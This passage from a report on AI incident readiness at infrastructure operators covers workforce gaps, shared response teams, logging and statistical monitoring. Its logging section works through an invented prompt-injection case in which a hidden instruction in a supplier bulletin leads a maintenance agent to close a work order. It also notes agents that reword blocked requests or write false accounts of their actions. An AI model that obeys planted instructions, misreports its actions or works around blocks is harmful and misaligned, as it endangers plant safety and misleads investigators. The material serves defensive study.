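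The surveys from ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, are larger but less informative about securing AI. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 16,029 professionals for its workforce study. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (2025) reports that 95% of them had at least one skills gap and that AI and cloud security were the skills most in demand. The 95% figure is unsurprising, since a single gap was enough to be counted.

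In a newer and smaller study of how AI is changing security jobs, published in July 2026, 82% of respondents thought it very important to establish when to trust AI outputs, and 80% thought it very important to know when to override AI decisions (ISC2, 2026). Control-room staff need the same judgement when a model recommends a switching step. But the respondents were considering AI in security work, and they rated the importance of these skills rather than their own ability. Of the respondents, 62% did not believe that AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills.

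Job advertisements also don't show how much demand there is for people who can secure AI models. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) cites figures from the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, showing that AI skills appeared in 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The report also says that AI-powered defence was the most common investment priority for the next two years, named by 36% of leaders. Many of the postings may therefore be for people who can use AI tools, rather than people who can secure a model.

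Skill with AI tools carries over to some extent. In a separate 2026 survey of 536 security and IT practitioners, SANS recommends that teams judge their AI tools by precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real problems that the tool catches), not by how many they have deployed. A SOC that learned to measure its own alert-sorting model this way would be better prepared to ask the right questions about a vibration model.

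### Do any surveys isolate infrastructure operators?

None of these surveys shows how well infrastructure operators can respond to an incident in their own AI. Energy companies and utilities made up 4% of the SANS and GIAC sample, or about 38 people, and transport and logistics another 2%. SANS does not report their answers on AI skills separately, and 38 volunteers would be too few to support much of a conclusion about thousands of utilities.

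The industrial control system survey covers a more relevant group, organisations that run OT, although these can include factories as well as essential services. Its published findings on AI concern the use of AI for defence. Muncaster reports that 33% of organisations are deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages, but the findings do not cover whether anyone could investigate those tools if they went wrong. A plant that buys an AI detector because it is short of analysts gives its existing analysts another model to monitor.

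Zorz reports that 68% of respondents to the same survey said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. Only 5% said they did not rely on veterans in this way. These veterans probably include many of the people who could tell whether a model's output makes sense, and they are unlikely to have written down everything they know.

*State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey report hosted by Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring, may also be useful. Its stated aim is to describe adoption, benefits and emerging risks, so it is better suited to showing where the market is heading than to measuring responders' skills.

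It is plausible that operators lack these skills, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from the literature that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, surveys of security teams in general, and the fact that the work spans several professions. A regulator could get better evidence by giving each operator a short practical test, such as a month of model outputs with a planted fault, and recording who finds the fault, how long they take and whom they have to call.

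### Workforce frameworks

Employers use workforce frameworks to write job descriptions and plan training. The two best known are the NICE Framework, which NIST maintains in the United States, and the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 40% of organisations used NICE, 34% used ECSF and 44% used no framework.

NICE breaks security work into tasks, knowledge and skills, and groups these into work roles. Since 2024 it has also listed AI security as a competency area, a set of related abilities that may be needed in several different jobs. The area includes protecting AI from attack, containing the AI an organisation uses, and countering people who use AI maliciously. OT security and supply-chain security are separate competency areas. An operator hiring someone to look after the model on its turbines would need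 to combine all three areas and add statistical skills.

ENISA published the European Cybersecurity Skills Framework (ECSF) in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. It describes 12 typical roles, including incident responder, digital forensics investigator and penetration tester, none of which is specific to AI. This may not be a flaw, because preserving a model's prompts and weights can be part of an incident responder's job, and a separate AI role might encourage other staff to ignore AI. But an operator that copies the 2022 incident responder profile into a job advertisement will not be asking for any of these AI skills.

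When OT security became a priority in Singapore, the country's Cyber Security Agency wrote a competency framework for it, according to an interview with the agency's Kok Wee Ong in the SANS and GIAC report. The agency modeled it on its existing skills framework so that employers and training providers could follow it easily. Its academy also teaches security staff in government and critical infrastructure intermediate and advanced courses that are not readily available commercially. Other countries could extend their OT frameworks to AI in the same way.

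### Certifications

Many employers rely on certifications to check people's skills. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 64% of organisations did so, while 49% used tests at the hiring stage. Certifications in AI security are still new. *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) reported in July that ISC2 was still developing one. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reported that ISC2 started a coalition in October to map careers in AI security, which suggests that the profession is still working out what the jobs are.

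Existing commercial training tends to focus on management or attack. In 2025 ISACA, an association for auditors and security managers, introduced a certificate in AI security management that covers governance, risk, and technologies and controls. It is for people who already hold a senior security qualification. SANS offers a course on penetration testing of AI systems, where the tester acts as an attacker. Learning to attack a chatbot should make someone better at recognising prompt injection, but it won't necessarily enable them to tell whether a chlorine-dosing model is drifting.

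No general exam can cover what an operator most needs to know about its own site: what the model controls, how the plant behaves without it, and which engineer to call. An operator should treat a certificate as evidence that someone knows the vocabulary and the common attacks, then test the rest in an exercise at the plant. The people who can judge the physical consequences are often missing from such exercises. According to Zorz, leaders in the SANS industrial survey said that enterprise IT security staff were required in 83% of their OT tabletop exercises (discussion-based rehearsals), but plant managers, frontline engineers and control-room staff were required in only 58%.

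### Hiring specialists or training existing staff

A specialist who has trained and broken models for years will notice odd behaviour that an analyst fresh from a short course would miss, and can also set up the tests, choose the drift measures and teach everyone else. An operator that builds its own models, or lets AI act on a physical process, should employ at least one such specialist.

Specialists take a long time to hire. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 55% of organisations said they took at least six months to fill senior security posts, which require 10 to 15 years of experience, compared with 10% for entry-level posts. These figures cover security jobs in general, and candidates who also know machine learning are likely to be harder to find.

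One specialist also can't cover every shift. Someone who works 40 of the week's 168 hours is on duty 24% of the time. If only the specialist can recognise a misbehaving model, most incidents will begin when nobody on shift can recognise them. Hugging Face's intrusion, for example, ran through a weekend. The specialist will also need months to learn the plant, with help from the one or two veterans everyone else already depends on.

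The missing skills differ by role. An experienced control engineer at a waterworks already knows what a wrong dosing rate looks like and needs to learn only enough about models to recognize when their output shouldn't be trusted. SOC analysts need to know which models the operator runs, what normal output looks like, what evidence to save and whom to call. Data scientists need enough security training to know that an attack should be ruled out before they retrain a drifting model.

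The main obstacle to training is time. In the SANS and GIAC survey, 60% of organisations said workload left too little time for it, and 54% named budgets. Of the organisations surveyed, 42% had a security team of no more than 10 people, and taking two people off shift for a week leaves a team that small short-staffed. Short training can also create false confidence, because an analyst may declare a poisoned model safe after only two days of instruction.

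Changes in junior jobs could make cross-training harder later. SOC analysts have traditionally learned by handling routine alerts, and AI now does more of that work. SANS reports that SOC analysts top the list of roles AI is reducing, at 32%, but the underlying chart describes changes in the roles' tasks, and fewer than a fifth of organisations reported cutting headcount. So far, analysts have mainly lost practice. An operator that gives routine alerts to AI will need another way to teach juniors what normal activity looks like, perhaps by having them check a sample of the AI's decisions.

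For most operators, the best approach is probably to train all SOC and control room staff to handle the first hour of an AI incident and bring in specialists after that. Everyone on shift should be able to recognise that a model may be misbehaving, save the evidence and start the fallback. Far fewer people need to know how to find a backdoor or validate a restored model, and that work can usually wait until morning if the plant is running safely without the AI. The operator can get those skills from its own data scientists, the AI provider or a contracted consultancy, provided they have agreed in advance to come when called.

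## Why do infrastructure operators struggle to fill these gaps?

Training a whole shift for the first hour of an AI incident doesn't help a utility that has no security staff. In StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds*, Mischa Beckett of GDIT, a government contractor, describes water facilities with four or five employees who may know nothing about IT or cyber security. Keeping one SOC analyst on duty around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or about five allowing for holidays and sick leave, so a facility that size would have to roughly double its staff.

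A plant of that size will not have its own SOC, however much the job market improves. It probably uses less AI than a large utility, but a supplier can add a model to an existing product in a routine update. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, the report of a workshop run by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, identifies differences in resources between providers as a major influence on how well they can manage AI risks.

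Larger operators can hire in principle, but many lack the money. In 2025, 68% of state, local, tribal and territorial organisations had too little budget for their major cyber security priorities, according to the Center for Internet Security's *New MS-ISAC Report Reveals Growing Cyber Threats to Local Infrastructure*. Chris Jones, who runs an electric cooperative in Tennessee, told Congress that year that most operators feel they have too few workers to handle the threats, according to Route Fifty's *Critical infrastructure leaders must ‘wake up’ and invest in cyber, report says* (2025). People who want more funding have a reason to describe the shortage in strong terms, though a specific headcount, such as a staff of five, is harder to exaggerate.

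### Pay, purchasing and rare skills

Public bodies struggled to hire security staff before they had AI models to monitor. Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Cybersecurity Offices Need More Money and Staff, Report Finds* (2018) describes a survey in which more than half of state IT security offices had 15 or fewer full-time professionals. The obstacles included low salaries, better-paid private jobs and a lack of qualified candidates.

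Pay may matter less once people are in the job. The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of SOCs found that meaningful work did the most to keep analysts, followed by career progression, training and then pay, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC’s visibility gap comes down to staffing*. A county water district can offer meaningful work in keeping a town's water safe, but it first has to get people to apply, and the ranking covers only retention.

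Operators can buy the skills from a contractor instead, but purchasing rules can slow this down. A publicly owned utility normally has to write a specification, invite bids and get its board's approval, while a private one may need a regulator's consent before recovering the cost from customers. Suppose a utility signs a three-year monitoring contract in January, and its maintenance software gains an AI agent in June. The contract doesn't cover the agent, and adding it may require another round of bidding. This is an inference from how such organisations usually buy services, so it deserves less weight than the evidence on pay.

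Few people are experts in both industrial plants and AI models, partly because many security analysts never see plant data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that only 45% of respondents to the SOC survey fully or partly monitored OT or internet-connected devices through their SOC, though some of the others presumably have no plant to monitor. Many power plants and water utilities are also losing skilled workers to retirement, according to CyberScoop. These workers already know the process and could have learned enough about AI models fairly quickly.

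### Fewer places to learn

Automating routine alerts could also make senior staff scarcer by leading employers to train fewer juniors. Senior posts require 10 to 15 years' experience, so the full effect of training fewer juniors in 2026 will appear in the late 2030s. Individual employers have little reason to prevent this, because automating junior work saves them money now and they can hope to hire senior people trained elsewhere. Utilities that pay less than banks and technology companies would find it hardest to hire them.

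So far this is only a forecast, but security leaders and practitioners already disagree over whether management takes staffing seriously. In the SOC survey, 59% of leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Help Net Security links this disagreement to the loss of junior staff, because a team whose staffing needs are ignored struggles to build up knowledge and turn new analysts into experienced ones.

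### The attacks of autumn 2026

Security teams also faced more attacks in autumn 2026. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

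Attackers hit hundreds of American water systems in at least 12 states, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Many of the affected devices had default passwords or no password, or should never have been connected to the internet. Cybersecurity Dive describes a campaign against American water utilities as linked to Iran. Whether or not the attackers used AI, the clean-up fell to people who might otherwise have been learning to monitor AI models.

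It is hard to say how much of the extra work comes from AI. The SANS Institute (2026) found in its AI survey that 78% of organisations had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks in the past year. That figure doesn't separate confirmed from suspected attacks, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Security experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) expect more pressure on plants in particular, because AI supplies some of the specialist knowledge that attackers used to lack. If they are right, the extra alerts will go to the few analysts who understand OT.

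Operators have to deal with an intruder on the mail server today, but they can leave a plan for monitoring the maintenance model until next month. The UK agency thinks ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw, so an hour spent replacing default passwords probably does more good than an hour spent studying drift measures. Putting basic security first is the right choice for a utility whose only AI is a chatbot in the billing department, but a utility that already lets a model set chemical doses can't postpone monitoring so easily.

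### Do AI tools relieve the shortage?

AI can save a security team a lot of time, as it did for Hugging Face's investigators. If it also saved time on everyday alerts, a utility's analysts could use that time to learn about the utility's own models.

The two SANS surveys show that use is widespread, but they provide less evidence about time saved. The SOC survey covered 444 security monitoring staff and 69 senior executives. Of the practitioners, 79% said they used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined SOC workflow. The 79% could include an analyst who occasionally pastes a log into a chatbot. The 36% comes closer to measuring dependable use, although a defined workflow may not work well. The most common approach reported, at 38%, was to use a vendor's tool without customising it.

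Lack of skilled staff was still the top challenge in that survey, but only 14% of practitioners chose it from a long list of options. This does not show that most SOCs consider staffing their main problem. The survey also covered only people who work in SOCs, so it leaves out utilities that don't have one.

The AI survey covered 536 security and IT practitioners, and 57 senior leaders answered further questions. In 2026, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings of AI in threat detection and response, up from 45% in 2025. These figures don't measure how often the tools make mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* reports that the share of organisations actively using AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, so some of the increase in reported shortcomings may come from people who hadn't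 used the tools a year earlier. Only 27% of practitioners described their deployment as mature production.

The tools have also created work. In the AI survey, 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training needs, up from 51% the year before, and 76% now had a role in governing AI across their organisation. More than half said they had no formal audit framework for that role. The survey's sponsors include Google, Microsoft and other companies that sell AI or security products, which makes the unflattering results somewhat more believable. However, SANS has an interest in selling training, which is a reason to trust them less.

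The time an AI tool saves, after analysts check its work, depends on how many mistakes a team can accept. Suppose a SOC gets 200 alerts a day and an analyst needs six minutes for each, or 20 hours in all. An AI tool closes 180 of them as harmless. The analysts investigate the other 20 and recheck a random 10% of the closed ones, which takes 3.8 hours. That saves about 16 hours a day, or two working days for one person.

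But if the tool has wrongly closed the alert for one real attack, the 10% sample has only a one in ten chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the analysts would have to recheck 171 of the 180 closed alerts, which would bring their total back up to 19.1 hours and remove nearly all the saving. A SOC can do better by planting harmless test alerts with known answers and checking more closely the types of alert that the tool gets wrong. However, an analyst who has never investigated alerts unaided will find it difficult to design those tests.

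AI probably helps a SOC that has an experienced analyst to supervise it, but does much less for a utility with no analyst. In August 2026, more than 100 technology, security and finance companies called for wider access to defensive AI for critical infrastructure. Advisers cited in IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) responded that the challenge was turning those capabilities into operational readiness, partly by developing the workforce. A free detection model is of little use to a waterworks with five employees if none of them knows how to respond to its alarms.

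### How much help can governments give?

American operators that couldn't afford consultants used to have free help from CISA, but the agency is short of staff itself. Nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, have left since January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). An internal memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained in November 2025 put the vacancy rate at about 40% in key mission areas.

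Policy has since shifted from cutting staff to hiring. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the administration's budget for the next year proposed cutting as many as 766 more posts. By then the agency planned more than 300 hires, and in June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, set a goal of about 600. In September roughly 250 people had tentative job offers and were waiting to start. Even if all 600 arrive, they will replace only about 60% of those who left, and they will need time to learn about local utilities. Axios also reported that CISA had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025.

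CISA now wants infrastructure experts with broad knowledge rather than specialists in one sector. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wants people who can "pivot from day to day" (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). This makes sense for most of the agency's work because it has few staff and covers many sectors. A generalist can tell both a hospital and a port how to preserve a model's logs, but would have to find someone who understands water treatment to help with a suspect chlorine-dosing model.

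CISA has ended its free Incident Management Reviews, Cyber Resilience Reviews and several other free assessments for operators, according to *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026). Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger that the replacement is a self-service questionnaire. A utility can use one to check whether it has a response plan, but staff who have never handled an AI incident are unlikely to spot what the plan is missing.

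CISA has also started a programme called CI Fortify, which could help with AI incidents even though AI isn't its purpose. It urges operators to prepare to disconnect from outside networks, restore systems while isolated and run manually if necessary. A plant that has practised this would find it easier to switch off a suspect model. But the programme's pilot assessments prioritise infrastructure that serves the military, according to AFCEA's *CISA To Reinstate 329 Positions*, so a small-town waterworks may wait a long time for one.

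It is not yet clear how much the cuts have weakened CISA's support. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine how the cuts have affected the agency's ability to protect critical infrastructure. They noted that little is known about how CISA has replaced the lost knowledge. They are political opponents of the administration, but an audit would be useful regardless.

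State governments are taking on more of the work without enough money to do it. Beckett's remark about small water facilities concerned a September 2026 report by GDIT and NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026) says that state authorities told GDIT and NASCIO they needed more funding, federal support and staff. According to StateScoop, nearly 90% of the state chief information officers surveyed were highly concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure. It also reports that 65% had infrastructure security money in their budgets for the state's own executive agencies, but only 31% had any for local governments and special districts, which run many waterworks, and 22% had no dedicated money at all.

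Those figures measure protection against cyberattacks in general, not readiness for AI incidents. The collection method is also unclear. NASCIO's *The Expanding Cyber Perimeter* describes existing data and interviews with state security chiefs, while GDIT's *The Expanding Cyber Perimeter* describes a survey across all 50 states. Both descriptions can be true if the percentages come from an earlier survey. States have officials responsible for AI, but many lack staff, funding and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

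Industry is asking the US government to do more. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure sectors, government and the security community. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-enabled defences for plants and resilience during disruption. The recommendations include better funding for operators with few resources, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026).

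The coalition represents suppliers. Its founders in 2022 included Claroty, Honeywell and Nozomi Networks, which sell security or control products for plants and would benefit if governments paid operators to buy more of them. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, and spare parts and practice in manual operation would help after an AI failure as much as after an attack. But a grant for products won't help operators pay the analysts who use them unless it also covers wages.

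### Sharing scarce people

Operators that can't each hire a specialist can share one. Suppose 40 small waterworks pay for a joint team of five analysts, one control engineer and one data scientist. If the salaries are similar, each waterworks pays less than a fifth of one salary and has someone to call at any hour. The table compares this with other ways of sharing. Its judgements about AI incidents are inferences, because these arrangements were developed for ordinary attacks and storms.

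| Arrangement | What an operator gets | Likely weakness in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Managed security provider | A hired SOC that watches around the clock | Its analysts may not know the plant, and the contract may not cover models |
| Shared regional team | Specialists who get to know a group of similar plants | It needs steady public money or dues, and several members may need help at once |
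| Mutual aid | Staff on loan from another utility | The lender may be dealing with the same incident |
| Sector information-sharing centre | Warnings and advice from other members | Nobody comes to the plant to do the work |

Hiring a managed security provider is the quickest solution for a medium-sized utility that has money but can't recruit. Pew's 2018 article reported advice that states outsource threat monitoring. For AI, the utility would have to give the provider the model's inputs and outputs and the phone number of an engineer who can interpret them. Otherwise the provider can monitor only the server.

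The best evidence for shared public support comes from Tennessee, which passed nearly all of its federal cyber security grant on to local governments. Organisations that took part consistently for three years raised their overall security maturity by 19.2%, and public works bodies by more than 28%, according to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The gains covered threat detection and incident response. Organisations that stay in a programme for three years are probably more committed than those that drop out, so a typical utility might gain less. The scores don't measure the ability to investigate an AI model, but a utility that keeps logs and rehearses its response has a better starting point for developing it.

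Such programmes depend on funding that may not last. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee are pressing Congress to renew the grant programme. GDIT and NASCIO want states to find sustainable funding and expand shared services. GDIT has a stake in this because, according to its *State-Level Cyber Commands*, it runs security operations in Virginia.

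Mutual aid costs less, and power companies have long lent each other repair crews after storms. This works because a storm hits one region and leaves crews elsewhere free. A faulty update to an AI product can hit every customer on the same night, though once one utility has diagnosed the fault, the others can use the diagnosis. Texas is trying a related approach with Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in which volunteers and technology from security and AI companies will help protect the water sector. Six months is long enough to find exposed devices and write plans, but an operator needs people who will still be available if its model fails two years later.

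Information-sharing centres could spread that kind of diagnosis quickly if the utilities that most need it are members. *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond* (Lohrmann, 2025) reports that the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, lost its federal funding and moved to paid membership. A fee that a city can easily afford may keep out a rural water district. CISA is also setting up a framework for working with industry that lets its regional directors form local groups of operators. Those groups could be a good place to organise a shared team, if someone funds it.

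A shared regional team looks like the best choice for the smallest utilities, because each specialist can serve many similar plants and learn how they work. But the team can't fully replace local staff, because someone at the waterworks has to answer the phone and know how to run the dosing pump by hand. At a utility with only five employees, that person may be asleep or on holiday.

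## What must be logged to detect and investigate an AI incident?

Specialists called in after an AI incident can investigate only what the operator's systems have already recorded. CoSAI lists 12 attributes it considers essential for detecting and investigating AI incidents. Most are simple facts, such as the time, account and model version, but many products don't record all of them unless someone turns on logging.

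### One log record, field by field

Suppose a water company has an assistant that answers technicians' questions about pumps and can open and close work orders. An attacker has hidden an instruction in a supplier's bulletin, which is stored in the assistant's document library. One night a technician asks about pump 3. The table shows a record of that exchange, using CoSAI's fields and invented values. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process.

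| Field | Value in this record | What investigators could not establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 24 November 2026, 02:14:07 UTC | Whether the agent acted before or after the pump's first vibration alarm |
| Identity | Agent account maint-ai-01, acting for technician 4417 | Whether the AI or the technician closed the work order |
| Prompt | "Is pump 3 due for a bearing inspection?", with version 12 of the system instructions | Whether the technician asked for the closure |
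| Output | "No. The interval is now 24 months." | Why the technician left pump 3 alone |
| Model name and version | Requested "assistant-latest", received the build of 18 November | Whether the provider had changed the model since it last behaved well |
| Retrieved documents | Supplier bulletin 112, revision C, with its hash | Which document carried the instruction, and which other answers drew on it |
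| Tool calls | close_work_order(8841), result: closed | What the agent did, which its answer doesn't mention |
| Token usage | 3,900 in, 12 out | Whether someone was copying the model through mass queries |
| Latency | 2,300 milliseconds | Whether the service was overloaded |
| Confidence score | Not available in this product | Whether the model's certainty had changed abruptly |
| Drift measure | 0.08 for the week | Whether questions and documents had begun to differ from normal |
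| Trace identifier | 7f3a91c2 | Which entries in other logs belong to this request |

With this record, an analyst can see within minutes that the technician only asked a question and that the agent closed a work order after reading the bulletin. If the log left out the retrieved documents, the agent would seem to have malfunctioned by itself. The team might then go back to an older model and leave the bulletin in place, where it could mislead that model too.

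Software would write several entries for this exchange: one for the document search, one for the model's answer and one for the work order. The trace identifier ties them together. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, a November 2026 paper, describes a set of agents that each write their own log. It explains that staff have to join those logs to follow one request from agent to agent, and that a shared trace would let them follow it directly. This could save an hour during an overnight incident.

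Operators can find gaps in CoSAI's list by checking it against their own rules. Suppose the water company requires a supervisor's approval to close any safety work order. None of the 12 fields records approvals, so nobody could tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the log can't show whether the system complied, however many entries it holds.

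Logs also need to record failed attempts. An agent might try to close the order, be blocked, reword the request and succeed. If the log keeps only successes, this would look the same as succeeding the first time. Nian and colleagues found that current agent tools rarely represent retries, approvals and hand-overs between agents as separate steps.

CoSAI also wants operators to track whether users' inputs end up in later training data. Without that record, a team could remove a malicious prompt from the live system and see its effects return in the next version of the model.

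The log for a predictive model can be shorter, with only the time, the readings the model received, the number it returned and its version. The log should record the readings as the model received them, after any filtering or averaging, because an error or an intruder may have changed them on the way from the data historian. A version name is useful only if the operator's inventory of components shows what it refers to.

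### Protecting the log itself

An intruder who can edit a log can make their actions look like a technician's. Nian and colleagues rank log protection in four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log is append-only, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. At the third, each entry also contains a hash of the one before, so changing an entry breaks every later link in the chain. At the highest, the system digitally signs entries so that an outsider can check them without trusting the system that wrote them.

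Nian and colleagues reviewed existing approaches and found only two that offered any way to detect tampering. They report that a checkpoint that inspected each tool call and wrote a signed, chained record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of 1,000 calls. This delay is small for an assistant, because a language model typically takes seconds to answer. But a model inside a fast control loop may not be able to wait 23 milliseconds, so its log would have to be written outside the loop.

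A signature on a log entry shows only that nobody changed the entry after the system wrote it. If an agent writes a false account of its own actions, as some did at OpenAI, the system will still sign it. Records of tool calls should therefore come from the tool or a checkpoint in front of it, rather than from the agent's description.

Using an AI tool to read a complete log also carries some risk. The log of the pump 3 incident would contain the attacker's hidden instruction, and an AI tool summarising the log might follow that instruction. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI forensic tools and suggests running them in an isolated environment.

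### What the OT guidance adds

CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI in OT, and to give the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from ordinary user and machine identities. If an AI assistant used a technician's account to close an order, the log would name the technician, and the SOC would begin by questioning the wrong person. A separate account also lets staff disable the AI without locking the technician out.

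The agencies also ask for safe operating bounds. For a model that sets chlorine doses, the company might require a dose between 0.5 and 2.0 milligrams per litre and no change of more than 0.2 within ten minutes. A rule like this needs no statistics and works from the first day, but it won't catch a dose of 0.9 when the water needs 1.4. The agencies expect operators to move from fixed limits towards anomaly detection as their processes mature.

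Many plants have controllers that are too old to log any of this. The agencies acknowledge that older equipment often lacks standard data formats and computing power. But the logging can happen outside the controller. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it, and they recommend one-way transfers and audited staging buffers where data has to cross into business networks. An operator can record the readings at that crossing and the AI's output before anyone acts on it.

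If a model runs inside the controller, this workaround gives the operator only what the controller reports to the supervisory system. A collector that takes one reading a second can miss a valve that opens and shuts in 200 milliseconds. Old devices may also have inaccurate clocks. If a controller's clock is 90 seconds slow, an alarm can appear to come before the AI command that caused it, so the collector should add its own timestamp to every reading.

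### A control chart for predicted downtime

In statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, engineers measure how much a quantity normally varies and investigate values that this variation would rarely produce. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest using the method to detect outliers in a maintenance model's predictions of downtime.

Suppose a model predicts each morning how many hours of downtime a company's pumps will have that day. During a period when engineers checked the model against maintenance records, its predictions averaged 12 hours with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours. Control limits usually sit three standard deviations either side of the average:

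- Lower limit: 12 − (3 × 1.5) = 7.5 hours
- Upper limit: 12 + (3 × 1.5) = 16.5 hours

If the predictions follow a bell curve, a healthy model will cross a limit on 0.27% of days, or about once a year. A prediction of six hours would trigger an alert at once.

A careful intruder would make a less obvious change. Suppose falsified vibration readings lower the average prediction by one standard deviation, to 10.5 hours, so that worn pumps look sound. The predictions cross the lower limit on 2.3% of days, so the first alert takes 44 days on average. Engineers often add a second rule that triggers an alert after eight predictions in a row on the same side of the original average. In this case, 84% of predictions fall below the original average of 12 hours, and a run of eight takes about 19 days on average. The second rule also causes more false alarms, because a healthy model will produce such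 a run by chance about every 255 days.

These figures assume that each day's prediction is independent of the last. Because a worn pump stays worn, real predictions tend to resemble those of the day before, so the second rule would raise more false alarms than calculated. The team should also keep the original average and limits fixed until engineers have checked the model again. If software recalculates them every month, an intruder who lowers the readings slowly enough will lower the limits too.

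### How rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

One false alarm a year is easy to live with, but a large company might keep 200 such charts. At one check a day, that makes 73,000 checks a year and about 197 false alarms from the three-standard-deviation rule alone. Suppose intruders tamper with two models that year and the charts catch both. The share of genuine alarms is then:

2 ÷ (2 + 197) = 1.0%

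The detector correctly classifies 99.73% of normal days, but 99% of its alarms are false because normal days vastly outnumber attacks. An analyst who has closed dozens of false alarms in a row will probably not examine the next one closely.

Widening the limits to four standard deviations would cut false alarms to about five a year, but the intruder's shift of one standard deviation would then take about two years to trigger an alert. A second, independent check works better. Suppose an engineer compares each flagged prediction with a handheld vibration reading, which confirms 90% of real tampering and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. Each year, about ten false alarms and an average of 1.8 genuine ones would remain, so roughly 15% of the remaining alarms would be genuine. The engineer would have to make about 200 trips a year, or four a week.

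A small waterworks with three charts would get about three false alarms a year and could investigate each one properly, so this work is easier for a small operator than for a large one.

### Why ordinary SOC tools miss these signals

SOC tools mostly look for malicious files, suspicious logins and traffic to known bad addresses. In the pump 3 incident, the agent used a valid account to read a document and close an order, both of which it was allowed to do. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that access controls check one request at a time, so they can approve every step of a harmful sequence. An agent may have permission to open a confidential network diagram and to email a supplier, but it shouldn't email the supplier right after opening the diagram.

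Access controls also tend to lose track of who started a request. A technician may ask an assistant, which passes the job to a scheduling agent, which calls the work-order system. Tallam points out that existing systems usually keep only one member of this chain, typically the most recent caller. Data-loss prevention tools inspect content as it leaves the network, so they could stop a customer list but could not check whether anyone had authorised the plan that produced it.

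Tallam proposes a new architecture to fix these problems and so has a reason to stress them. Most SOCs already have part of the remedy, which is software that collects logs from many systems and correlates events over time. CoSAI recommends feeding AI logs into it. Once the software has the tool calls and trace identifiers, an analyst can write a rule to detect a sequence of actions. But *AgentTrace* (2026), a proposal for structured logging of agents, argues that current security tools are designed for predictable software with a limited range of actions. An agent may cause the same harm through different actions each time, so a rule that matches one exact sequence will miss others.

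Predictive models present a simpler problem: their readings and predictions usually sit in a historian that the SOC doesn't collect from.

Existing tools can still gather some useful evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend collecting network flow and access logs for AI systems and tracking outbound data by device and identity. These logs would show, for example, that a new AI feature in a controller had started contacting its manufacturer's cloud service.

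### What MITRE ATLAS contributes to detection rules

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two catalogues of attackers' methods, ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise security teams to use both. CoSAI lists the relevant ATLAS techniques for five common AI system designs, from a basic language model to an agent that searches documents.

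ATLAS lists attacks for rule writers to consider and gives each a common name. A team that has written rules only for malicious prompts from users might notice from the list that attackers can also plant instructions in documents. Common names also make it easier for operators to compare incidents. According to AWS, versions 1.5 and 1.6 of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for security logs, expanded support for labelling events with ATLAS techniques.

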